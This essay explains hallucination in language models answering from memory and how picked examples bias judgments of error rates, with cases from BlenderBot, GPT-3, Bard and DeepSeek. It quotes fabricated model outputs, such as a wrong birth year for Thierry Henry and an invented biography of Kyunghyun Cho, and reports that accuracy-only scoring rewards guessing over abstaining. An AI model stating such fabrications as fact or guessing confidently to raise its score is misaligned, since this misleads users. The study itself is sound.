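# Hallucination in language models without retrieval: what cherry-picked and lemon-picked examples can and cannot show

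## Models that answer from memory, and the two kinds of example

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue any text it receives. When used as a chatbot, it can converse about almost anything, but some of its replies contain false statements. In one exchange, a person called the footballer Thierry Henry one of their all-time favourite players and asked a chatbot named BART-Large for its opinion. The chatbot called Henry a great player and added, "He was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams." Henry was born in 1977 and played for France. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) prints this reply next to one a human wrote at the same point in the conversation, which said only that Henry was good and is a retired French professional.

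BART-Large could not look Henry up because it is a model without retrieval, which means it answers from its weights and the conversation alone. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about 400 million in BART-Large, and they store anything the model retains from its training text. Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or document store during a conversation and giving them to the model before it answers. Versions of BART-Large that fetched passages from Wikipedia gave 1977 as the year.

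### How the answer comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the conversation and the part of the reply that already exists. For a conversation x and a reply y made of T tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

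Training increases this product for replies that people wrote. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained the chatbot BlenderBot this way and compared several methods of turning the probabilities into text. Greedy search takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search extends several partial replies in parallel and returns the one that scores highest. Sampling draws each token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often.

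In the Henry sentence, nearly all the probability after "He was born in" sits on tokens that can follow those words, especially years. The model outputs 1977 if training has tied Henry firmly to that year, and some other year if the tie is weak, because the procedure has to output something and a year fits. It never compares the year with a source outside the model.

Generation settings can make hallucination worse. Roller and colleagues barred their chatbot from ending a reply before 20 tokens because they had found that very short replies bored people. They observe that the rule forces the model to generate something more detailed, but it applies whether or not the model's weights hold the details.

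A false answer that arises this way looks just like a true one. The model learns grammar, a friendly tone and the habit of following a player's name with a birth year and a youth team, because these recur across thousands of texts. Henry's year of birth is a single fact that no pattern predicts. A reader who does not already know the year can judge the answer only by its fluency. Examining the model's internal states may not help much either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the resulting statement is true.

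Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a cleaner case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model should have abstained, meaning declined to answer or said that it did not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

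They also derive a bound on how often such errors must occur. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Now use the trained model as a judge, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test the judge on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and record the share it misjudges. Then:

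share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × share misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining, when the model learns from a large body of text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore output wrong ones, even if it writes well. By a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also argue that producing one word at a time does not in itself cause the errors, since people speak that way too.

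Henry's birth year doesn't fit that last result well. BART-Large's training text included Wikipedia, where such a famous player's birth year very probably appears many times. More likely, the small model kept too little of what it had seen. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) suggests a comparison with lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding some detail.

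### Three faults with one name

Researchers use "hallucination" for at least three faults: false claims about the world, claims that a supplied document doesn't support, and self-contradiction. The Henry reply is plainly the first kind.

Defining hallucination as unsupported text is older than defining it as false text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. In one of the paper's examples, someone gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count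 this answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

A reader can detect self-contradiction without checking a source document or an encyclopedia. If a chatbot mentions its dog and a minute later says it has no pets, the two statements conflict, and no reference work can settle which is wrong. *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting hallucinations, lists contradiction within an output as a separate type. Roller and colleagues also discuss contradiction separately from factual error, but the two categories overlap, since their example of a contradiction depends on the fact that Georgia is not in the Midwest.

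Surveys often divide hallucinations into two types. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the prompt or from retrieved text. A model answering a factual question without retrieval usually has no supplied document to be faithful to. From here on, hallucination means an output that states something false about the world as if it were fact. A fabricated fact is a hallucination that invents a specific detail, such as a date, job, court case or citation.

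One reply can contain several claims, so Liu and colleagues propose applying this definition by splitting an output into its separate claims and marking each as true, false or unknown against a stated standard. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and adds that his novels explore alienation. The remark about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the whole output is a hallucination. By the same method, the Henry reply contains an opinion (a great player) and two false claims (the year and the England youth teams).

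### Cherries and lemons

Anyone who writes about a chatbot has to choose which of its outputs to show. A picked example, as the term is used here, is an output chosen for how good or bad it is. A cherry-picked example is chosen because the model did well, and a lemon-picked example because the model did badly.

In *Cherry picking and berry picking in systematic reviews*, Aronson (2017) reports that the Oxford English Dictionary dates the literal sense of "cherry-picking" to 1849. The dictionary's first citation for the figurative sense, choosing only the best items, is a 1965 advertisement for a book about the tricks of discount shops. "Lemon-picking" plays on "lemon" as slang for a dud.

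Roller and colleagues used the two labels together in 2020. The first figure of their paper shows one of the researchers chatting pleasantly with BlenderBot. In the caption, they write that "This example was cherry picked" and refer readers to the conversation logs released with the code and to "lemon-picked examples" near the end of the paper. They do not explain "lemon-picked" in the caption, and it is unclear who coined the term.

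Those later pages include good conversations with crowdworkers (people paid small sums to chat with the system), labelled "cherry-picked", and two good ones with a researcher, including a comparison of Bach with Justin Bieber. Some of the failures come from the crowdworker logs, and the researchers provoked others themselves. When asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, BlenderBot invented an Italian football player. It described Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. Roller and colleagues point out that the bot's tendency to copy its partner, even claiming to own the same kind of pet, appears in the cherry-picked conversations as well as in the failures.

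A year later, Komeili and colleagues presented cherry-picked and lemon-picked examples under separate headings. Their main system searched the internet, and the labels describe how that system performed. For the cherry-picked conversations, they also ran BART-Large, without search, on the same human messages, and it typically either invented facts or fell back on generalities. Examples chosen to show the searching system doing well therefore often show the model without search failing. The lemon-picked examples show only the searching system's mistakes, such as crediting Bruno Mars with work on the song "Bodak Yellow".

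*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) continued the practice with a section on "Cherry and Lemon Picked Conversations". The conversations range from agreeable chats about yoga and hamsters to vague answers, factual mistakes and remarks that the safety filter missed.

The same few systems and datasets will come up repeatedly:

- BART-Large is a general-purpose language model with 400 million weights, which the researchers trained further on conversations.
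- BlenderBot 1, from 2020, is a chatbot in sizes up to 9.4 billion weights, and its standard version has no retrieval.
- BlenderBot 2, from 2021, adds internet search and a long-term memory of the conversation partner.
- BlenderBot 3, from 2022, also searches and remembers, has up to 175 billion weights, and was open to adults in the United States on a public website.
- Wizard of Wikipedia is a collection of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. The Henry exchange comes from its test portion.
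- Wizard of the Internet contains 9,633 conversations in which one partner could use a search engine.

These systems are historical, but they matter here because their papers give picked examples alongside measured rates. Recent models would be unlikely to get Henry's age so wrong. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures they recognised, and the models recalled gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), however, found that when asked about little-known people, some models often abstained while others, which the paper calls "fluent hallucinators", always produced a confident-looking biography. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also state that confident falsehoods persist in state-of-the-art models.

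In their work on BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues found it "relatively easy to goad our models into making factual errors", but such errors appeared relatively rarely in the crowdworkers' conversations, which opened with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on shallow topics. Someone who saw only the provoked failures would form a different view of BlenderBot, or of many other models, than someone who read the ordinary logs.

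A reader weighing a picked example would want to know how the outputs shown were chosen (the selection rule) and how many outputs someone examined before choosing (the search effort). The caption to the Henry reply gives neither. An error rate is the share of counted units (claims, responses or conversations) that contain a factual error, and its denominator is the total number of those units. Shuster and colleagues, whose paper includes the Henry reply, also report an error rate for the model that produced it, BART-Large. Annotators, the people who label outputs as correct or incorrect, found factual errors in 68.2% of its responses.

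## How an example gets picked, and how much it then tells

The Thierry Henry reply is bad, but nobody can tell from it alone whether it was lemon-picked, because BART-Large's error rate is 68% and most responses printed at random would also be false. An example is picked if someone read outputs and chose it for how good or bad it was. A false output chosen at random is therefore not lemon-picked, but even a dull correct answer is cherry-picked if someone looked through fifty and thought only that one fit to print.

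*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, contains both picked and unpicked samples. The conversations in its main text are labelled as cherry-picked. For an appendix, the researchers had company volunteers hold about 100 conversations with Meena and two other chatbots, removed a few potentially sensitive ones, shuffled the rest and took the first 10. These were not chosen for quality. However, the volunteers had instructions to open with "Hi!" and chat for 16 to 32 turns on no particular topic, so the appendix is a sample of small talk with the developers' colleagues. It is poor evidence of how Meena would handle a string of questions about medieval history.

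### Four points of choice

Someone who wants to show what a chatbot does can choose the question, the sampled answer, which part of the conversation to show, and whether to publish it. Most of these choices come up in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion among people experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

Roller and colleagues got BlenderBot to invent an Italian footballer by asking about Wojciech Zaremba. Asking about dogs would probably not have produced a fabrication. The wording of a prompt matters as well as its topic. One participant in the GPT-3 discussion thinks a badly written prompt can make good outputs extremely rare, while selection can make an output that occurs once in a hundred tries look normal. Another complains that people were looking for ways to make GPT-3 succeed and seldom tried to make it "fail in interesting and informative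 ways". Researchers who build tests from questions that models get wrong are also selecting examples through their choice of prompts.

Chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same question can get a different answer each time, and a user can keep retrying until a good or bad one appears. People can still pick examples selectively when the randomness is turned off. If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, it gives that answer every time, and a critic can truthfully report that it failed on every try. According to one participant, some of the GPT-3 failures in circulation arose this way, on questions where sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always have produced the right one.

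Where an excerpt starts and stops can also change how accurate the model looks. Users of GPT-3 could undo a turn or trim the end of a reply that ran too long, and trimming a reply just before its first false claim hides the error. Cutting can make a model look worse, too, for instance if the excerpt omits an earlier message in which the user supplied a false premise. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game through which many people used GPT-3, did not save the branches that players discarded, so even a full transcript left them out.

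Users then keep boring transcripts to themselves, and readers pass on the surprising ones, so people who never used the model also help select the examples. The opening post's main concern is a surplus of impressive transcripts, but according to one reply, critics like sharing bad samples even more.

Suppose 50 people each try five questions and sample four answers to each, and only the most striking answer spreads. The person who posted it can honestly report choosing from 20 answers, but the one that reaches the reader was selected from 1,000. One participant's remedy was to note where retries took place, or at least how many there were, and to include some runs in which GPT-3 failed.

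### Cases at the border

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birth year, happens to notice that the answer is wrong, and posts it. The user was not looking for errors, but they would hardly have posted a correct answer, so for everyone else the example is lemon-picked. The search effort is the number of answers, across all users, that somebody would have posted had they been wrong. If a million people ask one question each and the model errs once in 100,000 answers, about ten errors will occur, and the chance that none occurs is roughly 1 in 22,000. A stranger who sees one such post therefore learns almost nothing about the error rate. The user who posted it can judge the rate better, because they also know how many of their earlier questions went well.

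Company demonstrations can contain errors that the company missed. *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Google's chatbot Bard on 6 February. In an advertisement, Bard answered a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. It said the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, report that their news agency, Reuters, was the first to point out the error. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, which they attribute partly to the error and partly to a disappointing event the same day.

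Google showed this answer to make Bard look good, so it was cherry-picked, even though it is wrong. It was then lemon-picked when journalists singled it out from Google's promotional material. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) describes other examples in that material, in which Bard helped with recipes and a baby shower. Coulter and Bensinger counted more than a million views of the advertisement on Twitter. A large audience raises the chance that someone notices an error, but not the chance that the advertisement contains one.

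Google had a similar accident two years later. It released 50 videos, one for each US state, of customers using Gemini at work. In the Wisconsin video, a cheese merchant asks for help describing Gouda (Fortune, 2025). In an early version, Gemini said Gouda made up "50 to 60 percent" of the world's cheese consumption. Tom's Guide's *Google's Super Bowl ad had to be changed last minute* quotes a Google executive, Jerry Dischler, who said this was "not a hallucination" because Gemini is "grounded in the web". Dischler was using the word to mean text without a source. If hallucination means a false statement presented as fact, the Gouda claim is one whatever its source. But if Gemini retrieved the claim from the web, it isn't an example of a model working without retrieval.

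People also choose examples because they seem typical. Choosing one requires reading and judging outputs, so a typical example is still picked, though it is neither a cherry nor a lemon. It mainly conveys the chooser's opinion of the other outputs, which deserves more weight if they have read 500 than if they have read five. It also conveys an error rate poorly, because a typical response is correct whether the model errs 10% or 40% of the time.

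Some examples are picked because they are striking. In the BlenderBot 3 paper, Shuster and colleagues include conversations in which the chatbot superficially appears sentient, and they remark that it can be quite convincing "on occasion". Readers cannot tell from these conversations how often that happens.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 with a set of sample texts. In a footnote, the company admits that it chose them by hand, "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", but maintains that they are "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". The main text gives a rough success rate, which is more useful. Getting a good sample took "a few tries". About half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but GPT-2 could do badly on technical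 or esoteric ones.

OpenAI disclosed that one well-known sample, a news story about a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English, was the best of ten. Later, in May 2019, the company released about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling setting, so anyone who distrusted its choices could draw samples at random.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, uses several selection rules. It uses the most careful one in an experiment on whether people can recognise machine-written news. The researchers took 25 headlines with subtitles from a news website and had GPT-3 write an article for each. A program selected and formatted the outputs "to prevent human cherry-picking". Around 80 people in the United States read these articles mixed with real ones and correctly judged who had written them 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

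The paper prints two of these articles, chosen by how accurately people recognised them as GPT-3's. One was the hardest to recognise, with 12% accuracy, and the other was the easiest, with 61%. Both are picked examples, but a reader of the paper knows what pool they came from, how they were picked and what the average accuracy was over the pool.

The article that fooled most people reports a split in the United Methodist Church, with membership figures, dates and statements attributed to *The Washington Post*. GPT-3 had no way to look any of this up, and the researchers mention factual inaccuracies as one clue that an article is machine-written. An output picked for sounding human is not evidence of accuracy, and may well be a poor example of it.

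Elsewhere the researchers chose the questions freely but did not select among the answers. They made up words with definitions, such as "screeg" for swinging a sword, asked GPT-3 to use each in a sentence, and printed all the results from one sitting without omitting or retrying a prompt. They captioned the results "Representative", though the procedure was stricter than that word suggests. They followed the same rule for a set of grammar corrections. In one of these, GPT-3 changed the meaning of a sentence about renting a house by dropping the word "cheap", an error that someone choosing examples by hand would have been tempted to leave out. For poetry, they tried a few prompts first and then printed four poems without selection.

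The GPT-3 paper promised 500 uncurated samples, and OpenAI lists a set of "unfiltered" texts of 2,048 tokens each among the model's public files. GPT-3 wrote these texts without a prompt, so they can show what its unprompted prose is like but not how often it answers questions falsely.

### The chance that a search succeeds

Let p be a model's error rate per response, and suppose that someone looks at N responses that are independent of one another. Each response is free of error with probability 1 − p, so all N are free of error with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

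chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^N

By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one error-free response is 1 − p^N. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error at four error rates.

| Error rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
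| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

A model that is wrong in 68% of its responses, like BART-Large, will produce at least one error-free response in ten tries about 98% of the time. A model that is wrong in 1% of its responses will produce at least one error in 300 tries about 95% of the time. Someone who keeps sampling can therefore expect to find an example that makes the bad model look good or the good model look bad.

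The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an example favours one error rate over another. It is the example's probability under the first rate divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a critic examines 300 outputs and shows an error. The critic was practically certain to find one if the error rate is 68%, and had a 95% chance if it is 1%, so the example favours the higher rate by only 1.05 to 1. Now suppose the same error appears in a single output drawn at random. The probability of drawing a false output is 68% under the higher rate and 1% under the lower, so the ratio is 68 to 1. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be 51% sure of the higher one after the critic's example and 99% sure after the random one.

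A clean response is weaker evidence than a hallucinated one, even when it is picked at random. One random clean response favours the 1% rate over the 68% rate by 99 to 32, or about 3 to 1. A clean response that someone found within ten tries favours the 1% rate by only 1.02 to 1.

An error is much more informative if the critic reports exactly how many tries it took to find. If the error rate per try is p, the probability that the first error comes on try k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. A first error on try one favours a rate of 68% over 1% by 68 to 1, and on try four by 2.3 to 1. On try five it favours the lower rate by about 1.3 to 1, and on try ten by about 380 to 1. Knowing that the unicorn story was "the pick of ten" also makes it more informative. If GPT-2 wrote something that good once in ten tries, OpenAI had a 65% chance of getting at least one such story, but if it did so once in a hundred,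 the chance was about 10%.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for each, but real searches often violate both conditions. If a model always answers 99% of questions correctly and always gets the other 1% wrong, asking it one randomly chosen question 300 times gives a 1% chance of seeing an error, not the 95% the formula gives, because every try has the same result. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai were likewise three tries on one question. Searchers who know a model's weak spots need far fewer tries. On questions where the model errs 10% of the time, 30 tries give a 96% chance of an error, even if its error rate in ordinary use is 1%.

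The Bard advertisement differs from an error found by a critic because Google had good reason to select against errors. Suppose, for illustration, that its staff caught half of all false answers and replaced each with a fresh one until an answer passed. The published answer would then be false about 52% of the time if the model's error rate was 68%, and about 0.5% of the time if it was 1%. That ratio is just over 100 to 1, compared with 68 to 1 for a random output, because an error that gets past a check suggests that there were many to catch.

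This figure is right only for someone who decided to check the Bard advertisement before knowing how it would turn out. Most people heard of it because it went wrong, so for them the relevant pool also includes the demonstrations that nobody wrote about. Such a pool grows quickly. If each of Google's 50 state videos had contained a single factual claim by Gemini with a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim in the series would have been 64%.

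### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no errors can be more informative than one that finds some. Ten randomly drawn responses without an error favour an error rate of 1% over one of 68% by about 80,000 to 1. But they barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%, because a model with either rate would usually give ten responses without an error.

Statisticians have a shortcut for what a clean sample rules out, called the rule of three. Ask how high p could be before a clean sample of n outputs became a 5% fluke:

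(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the error rate is p, the chance that n independent random outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. So if n random outputs contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The limit is 1% for 300 outputs and 0.1% for 3,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a sample would contain no errors at most 5% of the time.

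A small sample with no errors can't rule out a high error rate. GPT-3 completed five sentences with invented words, all of them correct or at least plausible. The rule of three is too rough for n = 5, but the exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 45% on the failure rate. Even that is generous to GPT-3, because each sentence came after the previous ones in the same prompt, so the five were not independent. If a reader checked 10 random Meena conversations and found no factual errors, the share with an error could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

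The bound also depends on the annotators. If they notice only half the errors, a sample of n answers in which they find none puts the true rate below about 6/n. The bound also applies only to the kind of question sampled. But if someone asks 300 questions from the areas where the model is weakest and finds no errors, they have bounded the error rate there at 1%, and the rate in everyday use should be lower still, provided they guessed the weak areas correctly.

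### When the best of many tells more than one at random

In most of these calculations, selection has weakened an example. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic sample selection* that it can also strengthen one. They ask which helps a decision maker more, n random observations or the n highest out of a larger number k. *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, a University of Copenhagen summary for general readers, describes an exam in which the candidate may choose the questions from a larger batch. A good answer is then less impressive than a good answer to a random question, but a poor answer is more damning. Whether the examiner gains overall depends on how the candidate's performance varies from question to question.

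Suppose each of a chatbot's outputs has a quality score θ + ε, where θ is the chatbot's average quality and ε is the variation between outputs. A reader sees one score and must judge whether θ is high or low. If a company shows the best of k outputs, the distribution of the score shown shifts upwards and its spread changes. A reader who knows k and the distribution of ε can correct for the shift. The selected score is a more precise signal of θ than a random one if its spread is narrower, and a less precise one if its spread is wider.

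If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten outputs has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a random output. Very high scores are rare under this distribution, so the best of ten usually falls in a narrow band above the average. With an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.24, because the best of ten is occasionally extremely good whatever the chatbot's average. The Gumbel distribution lies between these two. Picking the best of k outputs then moves the scores up by log k without changing their spread, so the reader learns as much about the chatbot's average from the best output as from a random one.

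The 2018 working version, *Strategic Sample Selection* by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, gives the exact condition for a single observation. A larger k always helps the reader if log(−log F(ε)) is concave in ε, and always hurts if it is convex, where F(ε) is the probability that the variation is at most ε. For the Gumbel distribution this function is a straight line, so k makes no difference.

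Suppose one chatbot's outputs have an average quality of 0 and another's have an average of 1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reader guesses from one output which chatbot wrote it. If the output is chosen at random, the reader does best by attributing anything above 0.5 to the better chatbot, and is wrong 31% of the time. If the output is the best of ten, a reader who knows this raises the cutoff to about 1.95 and is wrong only 19% of the time. A reader who thinks the best of ten is a random output keeps the cutoff at 0.5, attributes almost every output to the better chatbot, and is wrong 49% of the time, which is about as often as if they guessed at random.

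Not knowing k, the number of outputs an example was picked from, does not always hurt the reader so much. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a reader who unknowingly sees the better of two outputs does exactly as well as one who sees a random output, provided the reader has no prior leaning, both mistakes are equally bad and the variation is symmetric. A sceptic who strongly expects the chatbot to be poor can even benefit from selection they don't suspect. Uncertainty about k generally reduces what a reader gains. In a case with normally distributed variation and an even chance that k is 1 or 2, the reader still does better than with a random output unless they already lean towards acceptance.

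Many demonstrations come from someone who keeps sampling until an output is good enough, rather than taking the best of a fixed number. The working version also covers this kind of selection, which it calls truncation, and finds that with normal variation it leaves the reader worse informed, even if they know the threshold. With the two chatbots, a reader who sees the first output to score above 1, and is not told how many came before it, will be wrong roughly 40% of the time, because the outputs below 1 are hidden and those above it look much the same for both chatbots.

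Companies may have their own reason to disclose how they searched for an example. If the variation among outputs follows a Gumbel distribution, a company gains nothing by sampling more of them, because informed readers discount the result by exactly the amount that selection added. The company still pays for the sampling. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a rat race and conclude that the company would be better off if it could commit to not searching or to disclosing the search.

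This fits qualities that come in degrees, such as how engaging a conversation is. But a response either contains a factual error or doesn't, and Di Tillio and colleagues note that binary variation violates the assumption behind their theorem. We can use the at-least-one formula to check directly how far this carries over to factual errors, and the answer depends on which error rates the reader is trying to tell apart.

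One random output is far better than the result of a search for errors at distinguishing a model with a 68% error rate from one with a 1% rate. A reader who guesses 68% if the random output is false and 1% if it is clean will be wrong 17% of the time, averaged over the two models. If the reader learns only whether a search of 300 outputs found an error, that rises to 48%, because the search nearly always finds one, even at the 1% rate.

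For error rates of 1% and 0.1%, the order reverses. A single random output is almost always clean for both models, so the reader is wrong about half the time. The search finds an error 95% of the time with the worse model and 26% of the time with the better one, so a reader who knows the outcome is wrong only 15% of the time. This requires the searcher to report the outcome either way. With the better model, 74% of searches find no error, and if those go unpublished, readers hear only about the searches that found one.

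## What one fabricated answer proves about a model's knowledge

When asked about the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, GPT-3 replied that he was a former Go champion who worked at Google and had won a best paper award in 2013. Shuster and colleagues print this reply in their paper on retrieval. They include the whole prompt, which introduces a "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly" AI assistant, and say they used GPT-3's default settings. Cho, who was at New York University, told them which statements were false.

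GPT-3 got Cho's field right, but that may have been luck. The prompt is a conversation with an AI, and a person mentioned in one is more likely than most to be an AI researcher.

Someone who reads this biography might draw any of these conclusions, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. GPT-3 can fabricate facts about a person.
2. GPT-3 reliably fabricates facts when given this prompt.
3. GPT-3's weights do not contain the true facts about Cho.
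4. GPT-3 cannot tell what it knows from what it doesn't.
5. All models without retrieval have the same fault.

The biography of Cho proves only that GPT-3 can fabricate. One genuine case is enough to prove this, no matter how many replies Shuster and colleagues read before choosing it. The reader has to trust that GPT-3 wrote the reply without retrieval and that the statements are false, which Cho can check better than most people because they describe his own career.

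Showing that GPT-3 reliably fabricates on this prompt would require running the prompt again. If Shuster and colleagues drew only one reply, its fabrication rules out only fabrication rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. Ten fabrications in ten draws would rule out rates below 74%, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Kalai and colleagues ran a test of this size with a different question, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

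It also matters whether the wrong answers agree. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and getting four contradictory answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have learned a common misconception. Scattered answers, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, look more like guesses. The blog post also describes later retrying questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, to see whether OpenAI's staff had corrected the answers. Whenever someone retries an old example, the model may have changed while keeping the same name.

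A tester would need to reword the question, as well as repeat it, to show that the facts are missing from the weights. GPT-3 might name Cho's employer correctly if asked only for that. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model related to V3 that writes out intermediate steps before answering, reliably counts letters. It spelled "DEEPSEEK" one letter at a time and counted one D. They assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, V3's ten failures reflect how it handles the question more than what it was trained on.

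Showing that GPT-3 can't tell what it knows would require asking it about many people, both famous and obscure, and giving it a fair chance to abstain. The Cho prompt asks for creativity and never mentions abstaining. The prompt for Kalai's birthday does invite abstention, but it is about only one person.

An experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives much better evidence on this point, though for newer models. The researchers asked four models 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the researchers counted a disagreement as an abstention. The published scores imply that this method reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from about 30% to 20% and correct ones from 37% to 34%. So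 a model that fabricates often can still have usable information about which answers it made up, even if a single reply doesn't reveal it.

To show that all models without retrieval share the fault, we need examples from other models, and preferably a reason to expect them to behave alike. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. This makes it less likely that the fault is limited to one company's model, but the researchers chose the question to illustrate hallucination. The claim that all such models fabricate answers is also too strong if taken literally, because some recent models often abstain when asked about little-known people.

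### Gwern's asymmetry and the nonsense questions

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, reminded other users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern could nearly always find another prompt or setting that worked.

In this argument, "GPT-3 knows this" means that some prompt, with some settings, will produce the answer. One success proves the claim, but refuting it would require trying every possible prompt. Likewise, one invented biography proves that GPT-3 can fabricate, but no number of accurate ones would prove that it can't. So there is no contradiction if a model fabricates Cho's career in reply to one prompt and describes it correctly in reply to another.

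In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker concluded that GPT-3 "doesn't know how to say 'I don't know'" after asking it a series of questions, some absurd. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that a quoit contains three bonks, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I.

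A participant in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that blogs and magazines kept linking to Lacker's post as proof that GPT-3 was stupid. But Lacker had explained that he used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, in which every sample question is sensible and gets a confident answer. He also warned that other prompts could drastically change GPT-3's behaviour, and linked to one that dealt with nonsense questions.

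That prompt came from Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI. It described an AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two nonsense questions as examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 dismissed the question about bonks. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have got lucky, so *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested the idea on more questions, using a longer list of examples.

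GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The 29 includes "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 at first dismissed as nonsense. The author noticed that both sample questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the new answer. GPT-3 also gave its dismissal, "yo be real", to five of the ten sensible but unknowable questions, such as one asking for Larry Page's Gmail password. The author then rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight sensible questions, which don't count towards the 36. GPT-3 dismissed six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It had evidently learned something about nonsense from the prompt, but had also learned to dismiss sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples.

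The author always took GPT-3's most likely answer. For the bonks question with Cammarata's original prompt, the probability of starting with "yo" was 36%, and the second most likely start led to "A quoit has two bonks." If GPT-3 had sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities, about two in three would not have started with "yo". A critic and a defender could therefore each have found a screenshot to support their view without changing the prompt.

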